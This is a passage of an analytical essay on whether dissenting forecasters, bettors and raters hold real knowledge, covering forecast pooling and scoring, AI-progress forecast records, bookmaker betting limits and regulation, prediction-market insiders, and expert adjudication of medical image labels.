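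If a is 1, the pooled forecast stays the same, and larger values move it closer to 0 or 1. In this case the right value is 2, because the two people had entirely separate evidence. If they had read the same article, it would be 1. The Good Judgment Project estimated a from earlier seasons and used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite ones.

The formula is the same whoever disagrees. With a at 1.5, it moves the mean of 17% in the example down to about 8%, most of the way to the trimmed mean. If the two outliers have seen something the others haven't, this moves the forecast in the wrong direction. The error is smaller if organisers weight the forecasters before applying the formula, as the Good Judgment Project did. When the person who said 70% has the best record, the weighted average is 49%, so close to even odds that extremising hardly moves it.

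### Scoring forecasters before the outcome is known

All these weights depend on resolved questions, and some questions take decades to resolve. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the risk of human extinction as a subject with slow feedback on accuracy and no good short-term substitute for the outcome. For such questions, the organiser can instead score people against their peers by replacing the unknown outcome in the Brier score with the average of everyone else's forecasts.

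For the ten forecasters, that gives these scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Average of the others | Score against peers | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 0.018 | 0.903 | 0.003 |
| 60% | 12% | 0.228 | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| 70% | 11% | 0.347 | 0.090 | 0.490 |

The peer ranking matches the final ranking if the event doesn't happen and is its reverse if the event does. Over many questions, the score can still identify good forecasters, as agreement with others did among the volunteers Kurvers and colleagues studied. But it can fail if the other forecasters share an error.

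The score also penalises forecasters for using private information. A forecaster who has good reason to say 70% but knows that the others will average 11% gets the best score by saying 11%, because the score rewards predicting the other forecasters' answers, regardless of whether the event happens.

The two kinds of prediction are easy to confuse. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes an example in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of forecasts about AI. One question asked what percentage of panelists would describe progress as "rapid" in 2030, and the published report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who thinks rapid progress is likely, but expects most of the panel to describe it differently, would give a low figure.

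A recent design uses both peers and outcomes. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, start from the problem that a single outcome is a noisy guide to skill. If an event with a 5% chance happens, an expert who said 6% scores 0.88, while someone who knew nothing and said 50% scores 0.25. Their method replaces the outcome with a reference forecast, which it calculates separately for each expert and question:

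1. Set aside that expert's forecasts and the outcome of that question.
2. On the remaining questions, learn which combination of the other experts' forecasts best predicted what happened.
3. Apply that combination to the question to get the reference forecast.
4. Score the expert by the squared distance from it.

A simpler version scores everyone against the average forecast of the most accurate few per cent of forecasters. If that average is 4%, the expert now scores 0.0004 and the ignorant forecaster 0.21, which is the right order. On real forecasting data, Srinivasan and colleagues found that these scores predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did.

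But suppose a third person had a reliable tip and said 90%. Ordinary scoring would give them an excellent 0.01. WOMAC gives them 0.74, the worst score of the three, even though the event happened. The theory behind WOMAC assumes that each expert has an independent, imperfect view of the same underlying probability, so the method treats a forecast far from the reference as a sign of error. A lone insider has no protection from this, but several insiders might have some, since the method would come to rely on them if they had been right before, and each would then raise the reference for the others.

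Srinivasan and colleagues also give a reason to distrust some outliers. When only the winner gets a prize, exaggerating can improve a contestant's chance of winning. If 100 contestants all believe that an event has a 5% chance, and the prize goes to the closest forecast, someone who reports 5% like the rest has a 1% chance of winning. Reporting 6% instead raises that to 5%, because the forecast wins if the event happens. Reporting 4% raises it to 95%, because the forecast wins if the event doesn't happen. An unusual forecast in such a contest may reflect strategy more than knowledge. Organisers who want honest dissent should avoid rewarding only the winner.

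### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of AI are a useful case because many have resolved and the forecasters disagreed widely. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
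| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. An organiser who weighted everyone by their record on geopolitics would have given the most weight to the group whose forecasts were less accurate here.

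Later forecasts had the same bias. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

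The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its experts expected faster progress, with a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is only 4 percentage points a year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

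Trimming outliers can do only limited harm when nearly everyone makes the same error. On several questions, few outliers were high enough for extra weight on them to help much. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, was more bullish than most of its members. For the end of 2026, Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but AI systems had reached 94% by September. Todd forecast 23% for the same date on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, but the actual score was 53% a year earlier. Giving Todd all the weight would have raised the pooled forecasts but left them far too low.

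Who counts as an outlier also depends on who else is in the pool. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered a survey shared mainly through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. This median was higher than the forecast Todd later made for the end of 2026, which already stood out on the expert panel. A forecast typical of the survey group could therefore be trimmed as an outlier on the panel.

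Part of that success was luck, because the median combined answers given before and after OpenAI announced much better results from its o3 model. The median of the earlier answers was too low, and the median of the later ones was too high.

### Whether the high forecasters knew more

People who forecast fast progress in AI may have understood something about the technology, or they may expect fast progress in everything. You can tell which by looking at their forecasts on questions where optimism would have been a mistake.

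In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters forecast that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured directly from the air, and experts forecast 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Expecting more progress than the superforecasters was therefore no guarantee of knowing more. These results don't show that the AI experts were merely optimistic, though, because the climate experts were mostly different people.

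Epoch AI's survey allows a more direct comparison because it recorded people's general expectations before the results were known. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher forecasts for AI benchmarks than those who expected them later. The two groups were almost equally accurate, with average accuracy scores of −0.01 and 0.06 on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The survey therefore gives no sign that the most bullish people in this enthusiastic pool knew more about the coming year.

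The pool's forecasts were too low on some questions and too high on others. Its median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. It also forecast that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who finished third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her registered forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Unlike optimists, good forecasters apparently get the relative speed of different developments right.

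A forecast can be too high and still be useful. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an unusually fast path to superhuman AI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's co-writers, estimated that real progress on its numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%, at which a development predicted to take 12 months would take 16. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning around $65 billion. A pool in which most people's forecasts were too low would probably have gained from including this outlier, even though most of its numbers were too high.

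Todd's tally is itself biased, because Todd published it in October 2026 and many of the forecasts were for the end of that year. A forecast that events have already overtaken is certain to be too low, whereas one that looks too high, such as Todd's own median of $225 billion for revenue at the end of 2026, might still come true. The bias is too small to explain a score of 94% where forecasters expected less than a third of that, but it makes the overall count look more one-sided than it will when every question has closed.

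The questions also overlap. Scores on mathematics, programming and research tasks, and the revenue of the companies that sell the models, all depend on how fast a few AI systems improve. Someone who guessed that one trend correctly will look right on ten questions, but those ten successes are little better evidence of skill than one. Picking the best forecaster afterwards makes this worse. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. But in a large enough group somebody will have made almost any prediction, and famous successes are easier to remember than failures. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI, counted one success and four failures among the five it had settled by August. Five predictions chosen for their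 boldness can't establish how often bold forecasts succeed, but they do show the kind of failures we miss by looking only at successes like Schmidt's.

The Good Judgment Project avoided this mistake by choosing its elite forecasters from earlier seasons and testing them on questions from the next. Organisers could do the same for outliers. Before any outcomes are known, they would record who gives the highest and lowest forecasts, then compare those people's accuracy with the median's on later questions. Some of those questions should be about developments that might disappoint, such as the adoption of a product or the cost of a technology. If a forecaster is far above the pool on some of these and far below it on others, and is closer to the outcome than the median in both cases, optimism can't explain the accuracy, and the forecaster has shown knowledge.

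## What betting records show about excluding informed customers

Bookmakers, like forecasting platforms, keep records of how well their customers predict. A platform may give more weight to people with good records, but many bookmakers accept only small bets from customers who seem to know more than the odds reflect. Regulators in Massachusetts and Britain published figures on this practice in 2025. The figures are good evidence that companies can recognise informed customers and choose to restrict them, but much weaker evidence about filters that remove informed people by mistake.

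### Odds and the closing line

Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet returns for each dollar staked, including the stake. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner, 2017) defines fair odds as those at which neither side expects to gain. They equal one divided by the probability of the outcome. If two teams are equally likely to win, the fair odds on each are 2.00. A bookmaker might offer 1.91 on both and keep an average of 4.5 cents of every dollar staked.

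Bookmakers begin with a statistical forecast and then adjust the odds. If too many customers back the home team, a bookmaker can raise the odds on the away team to attract bets and reduce its possible loss. It may also offer generous odds to win customers from its rivals. The last odds before the event, called the closing line, reflect late news and the bets of many people.

Closing odds usually imply very accurate probabilities, although they can't show who will win a particular game. Kaunitz and colleagues collected closing odds for 479,440 football games played from 2005 to 2015, with up to 32 bookmakers per game. They grouped outcomes by the probability implied by the average odds and compared it with how often those outcomes happened. After a correction of 3 to 6 percentage points, mainly for the bookmakers' margin, the two matched almost perfectly.

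This makes the closing line a good way to judge customers. Suppose a customer bets at 1.91 on a team whose real chance of winning is 55%. The expected profit is 0.55 × 1.91 − 1, or about 5 cents per dollar. Other people then reach the same view, and the odds fall to 1.74 by the start of the game. The customer's odds were about 10% better than the closing odds. This difference is the bet's closing line value, and the bookmaker knows it before the game begins.

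It takes many more bets to identify an informed customer from profit than from changes in the odds. After 50 bets like this one, the informed customer still has a 39% chance of having lost money. An uninformed customer who makes 50 bets at odds of 1.91 on teams with a 50% chance of winning has a 34% chance of being ahead. The informed customer needs about 1,400 bets before the expected profit is twice its standard deviation, the usual measure of how much luck could change it. But if a customer's odds were equally likely to move either way after each bet, they would shorten after at least 35 of the first 50 bets only about one time in 300.

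Closing line value has some of the weaknesses of scoring forecasters against their peers. It rewards customers who bet on information before the market odds reflect it, but gives no credit for information that the odds never come to reflect. It also rewards customers who know nothing about the sport but notice that one bookmaker is slow to change its odds when others do. And if a bookmaker trusts a customer enough to lower its odds after their bet, the bet itself helps raise the customer's score.

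### The effect of a stake factor

A bookmaker multiplies the normal maximum bet by a customer's stake factor to set that customer's limit. If the normal maximum on the bet at 1.91 is $1,000 and the customer's stake factor is 0.05, they can bet at most $50. The odds stay the same, but their expected profit falls from about $50 to $2.50. A factor of 2 would allow a bet of $2,000, and a factor of 0 would block the customer from betting.

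In December 2024, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked the state's licensed operators for their customers' stake factors and closing line values, to learn whether bookmakers base stake factors on how well people bet. It published the results in its *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) for a meeting that September. Operators were more likely to have lowered limits for customers who consistently beat the closing line and to have raised them for customers who did not.

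On average, operators had limited 0.64% of accounts. Of the limited accounts, 12.7% could bet less than 1% of the normal stake and another 57.6% could bet between 1% and 24% of it, so about seven in ten could bet less than a quarter. Only 3.4% could still bet three-quarters or more.

The commission published the direction of the correlation but not its size. It requested closing line values only for accounts whose stake factor was above or below the default. The analysis therefore compares customers operators had limited with those they had favoured, and can't show how many informed customers kept the normal limit. The commission notes that other factors probably affect operators' decisions.

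In June 2025, the commission requested new figures for the same accounts. Most stake factors had not changed in six months, even where a customer's closing line value had changed substantially. One explanation is that operators rarely review a limit once they have set it, so a customer who was merely lucky at first may stay limited for a long time. Another is that people who can bet only a few dollars may place few bets, and an operator could reasonably decide that six months of small bets was too little evidence to change the limit. One option before the commission was to make operators review every limited account by hand every six months.

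Customers with raised limits were far more likely to be VIPs, who may have a personal host and receive special offers. *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) describes a test in which Pearson copied the habits of a compulsive gambler and lost $10,000. DraftKings, one of the largest American bookmakers, invited Pearson to its VIP programme after about a week, the day after Pearson lost $1,800 on basketball. This is one reporter's experience, but it fits the pattern in the Massachusetts data. In October 2026, CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* drew the same contrast.

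### How much likelier British winners were to face restrictions

Britain's figures are larger and include profits. Andrew Rhodes, the head of the country's Gambling Commission, published them in July 2025 in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK*. Some of the largest online bookmakers had 14,923,840 active accounts between them and had restricted 643,779 (4.31%) for commercial reasons (Rhodes, 2025). The table shows which restrictions they used. The shares add up to more than 100% because one account can have several.

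| Restriction | Share of restricted accounts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Lower stake factor | 62.17% | 400,000 |
| Closed account | 51.69% | 333,000 |
| No bets accepted, but account left open | 19.15% | 123,000 |
| Limits on certain markets only | 5.72% | 37,000 |

Many of the cuts were severe. Of the accounts with a lower stake factor, 36.22% could bet between 1% and 9% of the normal maximum, and 22.41% could bet less than 1%. The published percentages for all the bands add up to 101.6%, so at least one must be slightly wrong or some bands must overlap.

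Among restricted accounts, 46.78% had made a profit over their lifetime, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* describes restricted customers as twice as likely to be in profit, but the ratio is about 1.8. How much more likely a profitable customer is to be restricted is a different figure, which has to be calculated from the number of accounts in each group.

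| Lifetime result | Active accounts | Restricted accounts | Share restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 3.79 million | 301,000 | 7.9% |
| Loss | 10.83 million | 330,000 | 3.1% |

Profitable accounts were therefore about 2.6 times as likely to be restricted as losing ones, assuming that the 25.42% covers all active accounts, including restricted ones, as the wording suggests. If it covers only unrestricted accounts, the ratio is about 2.5. In either case, about 92% of profitable accounts had no restriction.

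Profit is a poor measure of knowledge, however. Someone who has placed a single bet at 1.91 on an even contest has a 50% chance of being in profit, and the British figures don't show how many bets each account had placed. If many of the 3.79 million profitable accounts belong to people who were just lucky, the ratio for informed customers could be much higher than 2.6. Two other things push the ratio up but have nothing to do with knowledge. Some customers profit from promotional offers or from differences between bookmakers' odds. And a customer whose account is closed while they are ahead stays ahead, while those who keep betting tend to lose their winnings.

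Slightly more than half of the restricted accounts had lost money. Some of these customers may have been well informed but unlucky, since 39% of the informed customers in the earlier example would be behind after 50 bets. Others may have been ordinary losing customers whom the bookmaker misjudged. A regulator could distinguish the two groups by also collecting closing line values, as Massachusetts did.

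The British and American rates are not directly comparable because Massachusetts asked operators for the number of registered customers, which may include people who no longer bet, while Britain counted active accounts. Both rates count accounts rather than people, which may partly explain why 31.8% of those who answered a Racing Post survey said a bookmaker had restricted them in the past year. If someone has nine accounts, each with an independent 4.31% chance of restriction, the chance of at least one restriction is about 33%. Racing Post readers who answer a betting survey are also likely to be more serious bettors than most.

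### A betting trial that ended in limits

Kaunitz and colleagues found out what happens to successful customers by becoming some. They did not try to forecast football better than the bookmakers. They used the average odds from up to 32 bookmakers to estimate each outcome's probability, then looked for a bookmaker whose odds were unusually high. They placed a bet when

highest odds > 1 / (p − 0.05)

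where p is one divided by the average odds. If the average odds on a home win are 2.00, p is 0.50 and the threshold is 2.22. Suppose one bookmaker offers 2.30. Kaunitz and colleagues estimated that a home win is really about 3.4 percentage points less likely than p, so the expected return is 0.466 × 2.30 − 1, or about 7%.

| Test | Bets | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with closing odds, 2005 to 2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% |
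| Simulation with odds one to five hours before games, 2015 to 2016 | 6,994 | 9.9% |
| Practice bets without money, 2016 | 407 | 5.5% |
| Real bets, 2016 | 265 | 8.5% |

The simulations are the better evidence that the method worked. Kaunitz and colleagues chose the value of 0.05 partly because it did well in the ten-year simulation, which makes that result look better than it should, but the second simulation used later games. The real bets earned $957.50. At the planned $50 a bet, that would be a return of 7.2%, so the reported 8.5% may reflect smaller stakes on some bets. Random betting would have done at least as well as the practice and real bets combined about one time in 11, so those results alone could be luck.

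Within a few months, before the results were statistically significant, the bookmakers had begun to inspect some bets by hand, refuse others and cut the stakes. One allowed about half of the planned $50, two allowed about $10 or $11, and a fourth allowed $1.25. Kaunitz and colleagues gave up the experiment. They conclude that the market is "rigged" against successful customers, and argue that governments should either ban such limits or make bookmakers disclose them.

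The trial shows how quickly bookmakers can act, but its bettors were not an informed minority, because they knew no more about football than the market did. In each case, the bookmaker's odds were the outlier. The bookmaker could learn from their bets that its price was out of line, but it could also have learned that from its rivals' websites. Excluding these bettors therefore rid it of unprofitable business and deprived it of almost no information.

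### The reasons bookmakers give

In February 2026 the Massachusetts Gaming Commission voted for a rule on how betting operators limit the amount a customer can bet. The rule took effect on June 1. Its text, *205 CMR 238.30 Redline*, requires operators to give customers "timely notice" of a limit, with a specific explanation and a list of the markets it covers. Edelstein (2026), in *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You’ll Now Know Why*, reports that operators have 48 hours to send the notice, must send another each time they lower the limit, and must also write to people they limited before the rule existed. The Commission rejected "due to a business decision" as an explanation.

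Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* reviewed some of the first notices, which mention suspected coordinated betting, arbitrage and attempts to exploit delays in live odds. A DraftKings notice refers to activity "indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency".

That last phrase could describe almost any good bettor. An inefficiency is a price that doesn't match the real chance of an outcome, and a customer can find one by understanding a team better than the bookmaker does or by comparing two websites. The notice doesn't distinguish between these methods. Edelstein (2026), in *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited*, points out that two DraftKings letters with different reasons contained the same typing error, which suggests a template. The stated reasons may still be true, but an outsider can check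 little about them.

Operators had told the regulator that they limited the vast majority of these customers for violations, not for winning. Straight to the Point's *Take It To The Limit* reports that several customers who posted their letters denied the violations alleged in them. People who feel wronged are more likely to post a letter, so these cases don't show how common mistakes are. The rule may also fail to cover account closures. Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits* reports that several customers said operators had closed their accounts instead of sending a notice. A spokesperson for the regulator replied that the rule was written with limits in mind, not closures, and that the regulator would follow up if closures became a common substitute.

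### Where the comparison with raters breaks down

A bookmaker saves money by limiting an expert. Skaynews' *Sportsbooks use limits to restrict sharp bettors* quotes Jason Robins, the chief executive of DraftKings: "People who are doing this for profit are not the players we want." A labelling project wants correct labels, so dismissing an expert is a mistake. The betting figures therefore can't show how often an agreement filter removes informed people by accident.

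Betting records show that an organisation can pick out informed people from a large pool if it judges them by the right standard. Informed customers disagree with the current odds when they bet, and a filter that rewards agreement would count that against them. A bookmaker checks whether the odds later move towards the customer's view and, if they do, treats the early disagreement as a sign of knowledge instead of error. A labelling project could do something similar by recording which raters' minority answers later turn out to be right.

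Bookmakers impose many restrictions for reasons unrelated to a customer's knowledge of sport. Some customers open accounts only to collect promotional offers. Others practise arbitrage, betting on every outcome at different bookmakers to profit whatever happens. Suppose one bookmaker offers 2.10 on the first of two tennis players and another offers 2.05 on the second. A bet of $100 on the first and $102.44 on the second costs $202.44 and returns $210 whoever wins. Someone watching from the stadium may also bet on a goal before the bookmaker hears of it, but that person knows more than the bookmaker for only a few seconds.

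Bookmakers also have reasons to limit every customer's bets. Chris Andrews, who runs a sportsbook in Las Vegas, told the same reporters that nobody would accept a billion-dollar bet from Warren Buffett on a football game. In Vixio's *Massachusetts Regulators Question Wager Limits Imposed By Sportsbooks*, a member of the regulator's staff adds that very large bets could tempt people to influence the game. These arguments justify a maximum bet for everyone, but not a much lower maximum for people who win.

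A bookmaker can still use a limited customer's bets to set its odds for everyone else. If it knows that the customer usually beats the closing line, it learns nearly as much from a $50 bet as from a $1,000 bet. The stake factor then reduces what the bookmaker pays for the information, but not the information itself. By contrast, an organiser who down-weights a rater pays the same but uses the answer less. But the bookmaker learns nothing from a closed account, and in Britain more than half of the restricted accounts had been closed. A customer with a limit of $1.25 also has little reason to keep betting.

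Bookmakers that close informed customers' accounts don't necessarily make the market's odds less accurate, because those customers can bet elsewhere. Some bookmakers accept informed customers and adjust their odds in response to those customers' bets, and others copy the adjusted odds. The closing odds that Kaunitz and colleagues found so accurate were averages across bookmakers with different policies. A rater whom a labelling project dismisses usually has nowhere else to contribute the same knowledge. The project loses that knowledge unless another project labels the same items and the first project looks at the other's answers.

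### Bookmakers and exchanges that accept winners

iGamingFirms' *Sharpest Sportsbooks* (2026) names Pinnacle and Circa as the bookmakers that people in the industry most often treat as benchmarks. Pinnacle states that it welcomes arbitrage, the practice that other companies' notices give as grounds for a limit. The comparison relies on what the companies publish about themselves, so it is evidence of their policies more than of how they treat individual customers. Caesars, for example, advertises a maximum bet of $1,000,000 but can change it for any customer after an internal review.

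On a betting exchange, customers bet against one another, so other customers bear the losses when someone wins. The company takes a commission, which at Smarkets is 2% of a customer's net winnings in each market by default. Smarkets therefore earns $2 when someone wins $100 and has no reason to turn winners away.

A simple model shows how those customers pay. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a team wins, and the team has a 50% chance. One trader, called a market maker, offers to buy or sell the contract at any time. Of the people who trade with the market maker, 10% already know the result, and the other 90% buy or sell at random. If the team is going to win, the informed 10% and half of the rest will buy, so 55% of the orders will be to buy. If the team is going to lose, 45% of the orders will be to buy. An order to buy therefore raises the probability of a win to 55%, and the market maker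 must charge 55 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, it can pay only 45 cents to someone who sells.

The informed traders make the price more accurate, because orders now move it towards the correct value more often than away from it. But they also cost everyone else 5 cents a trade. If half of the traders knew the result, the prices would be 75 and 25 cents, and most casual customers would probably leave. A bookmaker that keeps informed people out can offer its other customers better odds, or keep the difference as profit.

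The most serious argument for letting bookmakers set limits is that banning limits would lead to fewer markets, worse odds and fewer promotions. Dorson (2025), in *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited*, reports that the consultant Dustin Gouker told the Massachusetts regulator to expect these effects. Gouker recommended that the state instead allow exchanges, prediction markets and bookmakers that accept informed customers. Casual and expert bettors could then use different companies, and public prices would still reflect the experts' knowledge.

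Opponents reply that a company should honour the odds it advertises. In a dispute that Card Player covered in June 2026, one critic objected to treating people who win ordinary bets like people who exploit obvious errors. A bookmaker could protect itself by offering fewer obscure markets or changing its odds faster. The law firm Wiggin takes the companies' side in *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*. It argues that nobody has a right to bet, so a company that warns customers about possible restrictions is not being unfair if it declines to explain one. Rhodes agrees that the British regulator can't tell companies whom to accept, but worries that limits push people towards illegal bookmakers or lead them to bet through other people's accounts.

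SBC News' *UKGC seeks fair spotlight on commercial restrictions* states that France and Spain do not let bookmakers restrict individual customers' stakes, and Racing Post describes an Australian rule requiring bookmakers to accept bets up to a set amount of winnings. Comparing the odds and range of markets in those countries with Britain's would directly test Gouker's warning.

### Insiders in prediction markets

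Some informed people face a ban at every bookmaker. The Massachusetts rules bar athletes, coaches, referees and team owners from betting on their own sport, and bar anyone with a bookmaker's non-public information from betting with that bookmaker. Rules introduced in 2026 also bar insiders from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on elections, sport and other events. Excluding insiders conflicts more sharply with accuracy there, because many people who never trade use the prices as forecasts.

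The argument for admitting insiders is that they make those forecasts better. Suppose a television contest was recorded months ago, and a contract that pays $1 if a certain contestant won is trading at 20 cents. A crew member who knows the contestant won will buy until the price is close to $1, and anyone who looks at the price can then tell that the contestant very probably won. If the crew is banned from trading, the price stays at 20 cents and people who rely on it will think the contestant probably lost.

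One argument against allowing such trades is that the people who sold at 20 cents lose 80 cents on every contract. They did not misjudge the contest, since they had no way to learn the result. If traders expect this to happen often, they will demand a wider gap between buying and selling prices, as the market maker did, or stop trading. The market could then become less accurate on all the questions without insiders. The crew member has probably also broken a promise of confidentiality, and a market that pays for such leaks will encourage more of them.

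Insiders may also be able to decide the outcome. Straight to the Point criticises Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets, for offering contracts on recorded events and on whether someone will mention a particular word, and would prefer markets not to offer them. A speaker who buys such a contract and then says the word makes the price accurate only by changing the event, whereas a team doctor who bets on knowledge of an injury improves the forecast without affecting the game. A rule could in principle exclude the speaker and admit the doctor, but the Massachusetts rules exclude people either for influence over the outcome or for inside knowledge, and it is often hard to prove which applies.

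The effect of a ban depends on who enforces it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that the federal agency that regulates American prediction markets had so far enforced few limits on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket. If only honest insiders obeyed a ban, the market would lose some of its best information, and ordinary traders would still be exposed to dishonest insiders.

None of the arguments for excluding insiders applies easily to labelling or forecasting without stakes. A German speaker who translates *Gift* correctly takes no money from the other raters and can't change what the word means. Organisers gain nothing by excluding that person, unless they pay raters from a shared prize.

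## Expert review and other alternatives to removal

When raters disagree, an organiser can pay someone to review the question or take the cheaper option of deleting the disputed answer. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, for example, leaves out photographs on which its reference readers disagreed. In two other studies of eye disease, further review recovered many cases that a majority of specialists had missed. But most review procedures depend on somebody dissenting, and they can fail if the reviewers share the majority's mistake.

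### Specialists who discuss disputed images

In adjudication, reviewers examine a disputed item and agree on an answer. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, tested adjudication on diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists graded photographs separately on a five-step scale. They then reviewed the images they had disagreed on, partly in live meetings, until all three gave the same grade. The table compares their original majority vote with the grade they agreed on.

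| Agreed grade | Images | Majority vote the same | Majority vote too mild | Majority vote too severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 1,478 | 1,469 | 0 | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 62 | 58 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 118 | 25 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 36 | 13 | 1 |
| Proliferative (most severe) | 16 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

The majority vote matched the agreed grade on 94% of images, but in 97 of its 113 errors the grade was too mild. It missed 25 of the 210 images with moderate or worse disease (11.9%) and graded 22 of those 25 as healthy. The specialists discussed only images they had disagreed on, so in most of these 25, one specialist had probably seen something the other two had not, and outlier removal would have deleted that specialist's grade.

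Many of the disputes concerned small details that one doctor can point out to another. Three ophthalmologists from outside the panel graded the same images, and a retina specialist looked for the cause of each of the 193 errors in their majority decisions. In 36% of the errors, they had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 20%, the question was whether a mark was a sign of disease or an artefact, such as dust on the lens.

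The specialists also found the standard definitions too vague to separate some neighbouring grades, so they agreed on more precise ones during discussion. Some grades changed because of these new definitions rather than because the others had learned something from the dissenter. The study had no outside test of the agreed grades, so if all three specialists missed a lesion, or the most persuasive one misled the others, the mistake became the reference answer.

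The main drawback of adjudication is the amount of specialists' time it takes. Krause and colleagues adjudicated about 3,700 of the images they used to develop an AI system, compared with nearly 1.7 million that had ordinary grades. They used the small set to choose the system's settings. Adjudicated grades also gave a better measure of progress. When the system received sharper images, its score for detecting mild or worse disease (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades. Against the majority's grades, it rose by less than 0.01, probably because the majority had missed many of the tiny lesions that the sharper images revealed.

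A more recent study with a similar design shows that the benefit depends on the disease. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) had three retina specialists label 6,904 photographs and reconsider disputed ones after seeing one another's labels. A senior ophthalmologist settled the remaining disagreements. The specialists' original majority vote found 98.2% of the images with blocked retinal veins and 97.4% of those with diabetic retinopathy, but only 84.5% of those with age-related macular degeneration. It missed about 147 of the 949 images with macular degeneration.

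The three specialists diagnosed macular degeneration in 17.4%, 12.5% and 7.8% of images, so two cautious readers could outvote one who recognised early signs. Expert review can still leave disputes unsettled. The senior ophthalmologist could not decide on 131 images, and the researchers excluded them.

### Reviewing errors in chatbot answers

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) used adjudication to check chatbots' answers to medical questions. The first raters were medical professionals, medical trainees and AI researchers. They agreed on 1,339 of the 1,741 sections that at least two of them had checked, but they agreed that there was an error in only six of those. GPT-5 flagged possible errors in hundreds of other sections. Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections, nearly all disputed, to both medical experts and fact checkers. The medical experts found an error in about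 84% and the fact checkers in about 75%. The first raters had caught only 21% of the errors that the medical experts found.

Agreement filtering would have badly distorted this test. If the organisers had kept only the sections on which the first raters agreed, GPT-5's warnings would have appeared to be right 2% of the time. They were right 90% of the time when judged against the medical experts' decisions. The 90% figure overstates GPT-5's accuracy, because GPT-5 had helped to choose the sections and the experts read its comments before making their final decisions. But a developer who saw only the 2% figure would have rejected a useful source of warnings.

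The reviewers were also fallible. Two medical experts reviewing the same section agreed 81% of the time, and pairs of fact checkers agreed 67% of the time. In 12% of their first judgements, the medical experts wanted to do more research before deciding. Nobody reviewed a random sample of the sections that had raised no concerns, so the study doesn't measure how many errors everyone missed.

The rules of a review can also favour one side. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined labels of factual errors in news summaries when either of two AI models disagreed with the original human label. Two of the researchers served as reviewers and saw the models' reasons. When both models contradicted the original label, the final decision favoured the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. If the reviewers could not agree, a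 majority vote among the original label, the two models and the two reviewers decided the label. When the models had taken the same side, they won every such vote by three to two, because one reviewer already agreed with them.

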